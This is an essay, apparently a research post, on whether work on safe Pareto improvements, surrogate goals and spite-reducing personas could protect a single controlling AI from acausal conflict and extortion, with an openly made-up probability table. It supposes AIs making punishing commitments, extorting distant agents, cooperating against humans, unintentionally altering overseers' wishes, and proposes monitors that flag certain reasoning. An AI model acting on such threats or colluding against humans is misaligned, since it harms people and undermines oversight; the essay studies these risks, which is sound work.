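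The April agenda's stated purpose is to prevent catastrophic cooperation failures between powerful AIs, and its examples involve AIs that can deal with each other directly. In one, two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource. Each can verify the other's commitment only after a delay, so both may lock in the demand before either learns that the other has done so. Neither AI has to reason acausally for this to happen.

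The Center on Long-Term Risk's case for SPIs in the agenda does not rest on acausal dealings, but the Center has given them as a reason elsewhere. Its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) says its staff were excited about SPIs "both for acausal safety" and for reducing the harm from AI conflict in general. That year they also wrote up earlier internal work on an "overseer's manual" for preventing serious mistakes in acausal trade.

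The persona work depends much less on how many AIs there are. The Center on Long-Term Risk's earlier experiments concentrated on suffering that results from conflict. Its *Model Persona Research Agenda* also covers AIs that might create suffering for other reasons, and so puts more weight on spite, sadism and punitiveness. According to its *2025 Plans*, the Center considered several subjects for its experiments that year, including how models behave in long interactions with one another. It chose personas, which would matter under a single AI even if no distant agent existed.

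Other researchers have stated an acausal purpose outright. A proposal on the funding platform Manifund, *acausal safety fund a team to do research and interventions*, sought money for a team to try to improve how AI companies train their leading models with human feedback. Part of the team would be housed at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The applicants argue that an aligned AI could lose everything humanity has by handling acausal dealings badly, or multiply the value humanity creates by handling them well. They add that even a misaligned AI could help or harm civilizations elsewhere that partly share our values.

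### When the research would make a difference

In 2022, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni described two conditions that must hold for research on AI conflict to achieve anything. First, powerful AIs must sometimes fail to avoid costly conflict by themselves. Second, alignment, meaning that an AI tries to do what its overseers want, must be either insufficient or unnecessary for reducing that conflict. If it were both sufficient and necessary, anyone worried about conflict could work on alignment instead. The three were mainly thinking of several AIs on Earth, but their examples include wars between civilizations, and neither condition requires the agents to meet.

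A singleton avoids one common cause of conflict, which is that AIs racing each other for power may find it too risky to stop and build tools for cooperation. But it can't use the usual remedies of inspecting a distant agent or showing that agent its own code, so the two may still make incompatible commitments. If the distant agent would have punished the singleton whatever it did, research on Earth could not have prevented the conflict. Research can help only where the singleton would have made an avoidable mistake.

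An aligned singleton can guard against such mistakes by asking its overseers before it does anything irreversible. When there are several AIs, this can fail because a catastrophe has left the overseers unable to intervene, whereas a singleton that has kept its overseers safe can wait for an answer. But the overseers may not understand the question, or the AI may have unintentionally changed what they want. It might also settle on a bargaining policy while thinking, without noticing that it should have asked first. Alignment therefore isn't strictly sufficient to prevent these mistakes, although it seems to come closer than it would in a world with rivals.

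If the singleton is misaligned, its designers are unlikely to control the details of how it bargains. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni think coarse changes to an AI's preferences are more likely to last, and they compare this to human evolution. Someone watching our ancestors evolve could not have predicted exactly what people would come to care about, but might have inferred from how those ancestors competed and cooperated that people would sometimes want to help or harm one another. Similarly, developers who can't predict an AI's final goal might still make it less spiteful. For a misaligned singleton, then, the persona work has a clearer purpose than the work on SPIs.

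### Time to think, and what could make it useless

The simplest objection to doing this research now is that a singleton could do it later and better. Even on Hanson and colleagues' estimates, expanding aliens are probably hundreds of millions of years away. A singleton could spend a thousand years on bargaining theory and should get much further than the few people working on it today. It would also want to use what it found, because a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) by definition doesn't leave it worse off. Some people conclude that every AI, aligned or not, would adopt good solutions to cooperation problems out of self-interest, so getting them deployed isn't a problem.

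DiGiovanni largely agrees, and expects AIs to use SPIs by default. The argument for working on SPIs anyway is that AIs are not overwhelmingly likely to use them, and that the conflicts SPIs could prevent might be enormous. DiGiovanni mentions that AIs might discover SPIs too late, after a conflict has begun, but this is less of a worry for a singleton that nobody can reach. The main danger is *lock-out*, in which an early decision makes SPIs permanently impossible or pointless.

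One form of lock-out stops an AI from implementing an SPI at all. Suppose that developers, worried about misalignment, strictly forbid their AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then kills every human, the AI can never get approval to adopt a surrogate goal. The developers could have prevented this by allowing surrogate goals when no human is left to ask. The same could happen to a singleton whose overseers died in a pandemic. Even if it came to understand the mistake over the following billions of years, it would not have permission to correct it.

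The other form removes the incentive to take part. If an AI has to adopt surrogate goals before it makes any other bargaining commitment, one that made other commitments first could not change the order by thinking longer. A singleton might still hold such commitments from the struggle that put it in power. For example, an AI could commit to punishing any rival that demands more than half, defeat its rivals, and then apply the same rule to agents in other galaxies.

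Extra time also helps less against distant agents than it first appears. A singleton can safely spend a thousand years on the general theory, but if it spends that time working out what particular agents have committed to, it could move second in a commitment race.

Decision theory may be the hardest thing to correct later. DiGiovanni counts even a resolution to follow updateless decision theory as a commitment. According to the agenda, the attitudes of early AIs and humans may influence whether later AIs have reason to use SPIs, but it puts this among the questions that seem less tractable or urgent, to be left to AI research assistants. Manifund's applicants argued instead that the work cannot wait for humans with AI help, because early developments may determine which decision theory future AIs end up with.

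DiGiovanni's order of priorities seems reasonable for AIs that can meet, but for a singleton the neglected question of decision theory is central, because the answer determines whether the AI has acausal dealings at all. AI assistants are also an awkward choice for researching this question, since they might bring the attitudes that need checking into the research. But it is unclear which attitude would be bad to lock in, since causal decision theory (CDT) would rule out both cooperation with distant agents and extortion by agents that only model the singleton.

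### Which uncertainty matters most

The made-up probabilities in the table show how much depends on lock-out. Each row gives the chance of a step, assuming the steps above it have happened. If all the middle guesses are right, research done now has a 1 in 10,000 chance of protecting a singleton from acausal conflict. The last two columns give the overall chance when only that row's guess changes.

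| Step | Low | Middle | High | Overall at low | Overall at high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One AI gains control | 25% | 50% | 75% | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 6,667 |
| Distant agents would threaten it, and it would take the threats seriously | 4% | 20% | 60% | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 3,333 |
| An early decision would shut out a remedy the AI would otherwise have found | 0.5% | 10% | 50% | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
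| Research done now would prevent this | 1% | 5% | 10% | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| The remedy would work on agents that only model the AI | 5% | 20% | 50% | 1 in 40,000 | 1 in 4,000 |

Doubling any one of these probabilities doubles the result, so the chance of lock-out matters most because we know the least about it. Our uncertainty about it changes the result by a factor of 100. A singleton able to reconsider everything would undo almost any early mistake. If decision theories never correct themselves and surrogate goals have to come first, permanent mistakes could be common. Finding out which case is closer to the truth would tell us more about the value of the research than a better estimate of whether one AI will take over.

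The same calculation is more favourable for a world with several AIs. Suppose there is a 50% chance of such a world, a 50% chance that its AIs face a serious risk of conflict, and an 80% chance that the remedy works, because the AIs can inspect one another. If the chances of lock-out and of successful research are unchanged, the result is 1 in 1,000, ten times the figure for a single AI. Someone with these beliefs should work on SPIs because of rival AIs and treat their use to a singleton as a bonus.

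### Prepare, wait or avoid the subject

People who want to help a future singleton could work out bargaining methods and build them into AIs now. They could give an AI a surrogate goal from the start, or follow DiGiovanni's simpler suggestion and put good material about SPIs into its training data. But the theory is unfinished, and building in a method too early could itself cause a lock-out. DiGiovanni warns that measures against lock-out might have large and harmful side effects. This is partly why the Center tests for narrow, unmistakable errors and leaves an AI's general bargaining style alone.

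A more modest course is to keep options open. DiGiovanni hopes to collect scenarios in which lock-out happens and distill them into a short checklist of warning signs for AIs and their overseers, but would drop this plan if most of the risk turned out to come from something a checklist cannot address, such as commitment races. The Center on Long-Term Risk has also published ideas on how AIs might need to become wiser before engaging in acausal trade. A commenter on *Worrying less about acausal extortion* thinks that fully understanding such trade requires solving philosophical problems that we probably won't solve soon without a superintelligence's help. The commenter therefore wants to preserve and improve our civilization's competence in philosophy so that it can eventually make the right decisions.

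Keeping options open can be risky. If SPIs become harder to arrange once another agent has committed itself, an AI that waits too long could lose them. Distant agents might also predict that an undecided singleton could still be persuaded to concede. Even so, waiting is less risky for a singleton than for an AI with rivals, which could lose a war in the meantime.

On Arbital, Yudkowsky advised keeping most AIs from thinking about distant superintelligences at all. He also hoped for safeguards that would raise an alarm when an AI began to imagine how such a superintelligence might manipulate it. Designers could follow this advice without first solving decision theory. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni similarly suggested that a manual for overseers might rule out some kinds of reasoning altogether, including this kind.

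However, Yudkowsky made an exception for an AI that acts in the world entirely on its own judgement, and a singleton would probably be one. The ban could protect the AI early on, but someone would have to decide when to lift it. It would also be hard to enforce, since today's language models have already been trained on text about acausal trade and will discuss it at length. And it would not stop issuers that had committed themselves regardless of what their targets think.

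The ban also conflicts with some of the research. Most work on SPIs could continue, because researchers can model bargaining between AIs that read each other's code without considering what agents in other galaxies want. That subject is harder to avoid in research on acausal decision theory, and the plan to give such questions to AI assistants would expose those assistants to the reasoning that Yudkowsky wanted to prevent.

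Before any AI takes control, it seems best to both preserve options and keep AIs away from detailed models of distant agents. Building in a particular method makes sense mainly where waiting would rule it out, and surrogate goals are the clearest candidate. But a surrogate goal deflects a distant threat only if whoever makes the threat knows about the goal, so the argument for adding one early is much stronger for AIs that will meet rivals.

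### When help could do harm

Research on conflict can backfire even if its conclusions are correct. An AI that understands acausal bargaining well may be easier to threaten than one that has never considered it. An AI known to be willing to renegotiate may attract more threats, and AIs that are better at cooperating might cooperate against humans. The Center on Long-Term Risk has studied when attempts to promote safe Pareto improvements might undermine them. Separately, its work on strategic readiness covers when an intervention is robust enough to carry out and which developments would show that it is time to do so.

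Under the made-up probabilities, even a small risk of harm would cancel the benefit. At the middle guesses, an early decision shuts out a remedy in 10% of cases, and research prevents this in 5% of those, so it helps in 0.5% of all cases. In the other 90%, the AI would have found the remedy by itself. If the research caused a lock-out in about 0.56% of that 90%, perhaps because developers trained a half-understood method into the AI, it would do as much harm as good. The more confident we are that a singleton would find the remedy without help, the less risk of a lock-out we should accept from the research.

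We may be unable to say which of the two effects is larger. Kollin, Clifton and colleagues discuss this kind of ignorance in *Bracketing Cluelessness* (2025), which the Center on Long-Term Risk lists among its research. People who judge acts by all their consequences often can assign probabilities to far-future effects only arbitrarily, so they cannot tell which act is best. The paper develops rules for setting aside those we have no idea how to benefit and deciding based on everyone else. The main objection is that such rules can rank options in a circle, with A better than B, B better than C, and C better than A.

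Under a rule of this kind, a donor who can't tell whether SPI research would help or harm minds in other galaxies should leave those minds out of the decision. This removes the acausal reason for the research. The donor could still count the research's effects on people who may soon live among rival AIs, given some idea of what those effects would be. Kollin and colleagues think bracketing favours helping people in the near future over trying to improve the distant future, which would also weaken the argument for much other s-risk work.

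### How high a priority?

Some people consider bad acausal dynamics the most important s-risk. They fear that an AI in another universe could blackmail ours into torturing everyone, or that ours could fail to make the trades that would prevent this. To others, worrying most about blackmail from another universe sounds like lunacy. Still others take ECL very seriously but can hardly think of a way it should change work on s-risks. They would rather study ordinary conflict, which has happened countless times in history and requires speculation only about how it applies to AI.

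The blackmail scenario needs all the assumptions of ordinary acausal extortion, plus a blackmailer with unusual values. The torture is the *concession* here, so the blackmailer has to want people in our world to suffer. An agent that wanted statues would have no reason to ask for torture. Our AI must also fear the threatened punishment more than it minds torturing everyone within its reach.

Even a low probability of conflict can justify research if the stakes are high enough. With the guesses above, someone who thought that ten times as much suffering was at stake under a singleton as among rival AIs should give the two cases equal weight. People who rank acausal risks first tend to rely on stakes of this kind, while their critics doubt that anyone can estimate the stakes or the probabilities. Even some who expect acausal dealings to be common, such as the defenders of acausal normalcy,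 treat ordinary AI safety as a straightforward priority.

The two sides could agree to fund research on spite and on rash commitments, since both also matter among rival AIs. They would disagree about funding the team that Manifund's applicants proposed, because most of its goals depend on acausal dealings being real.
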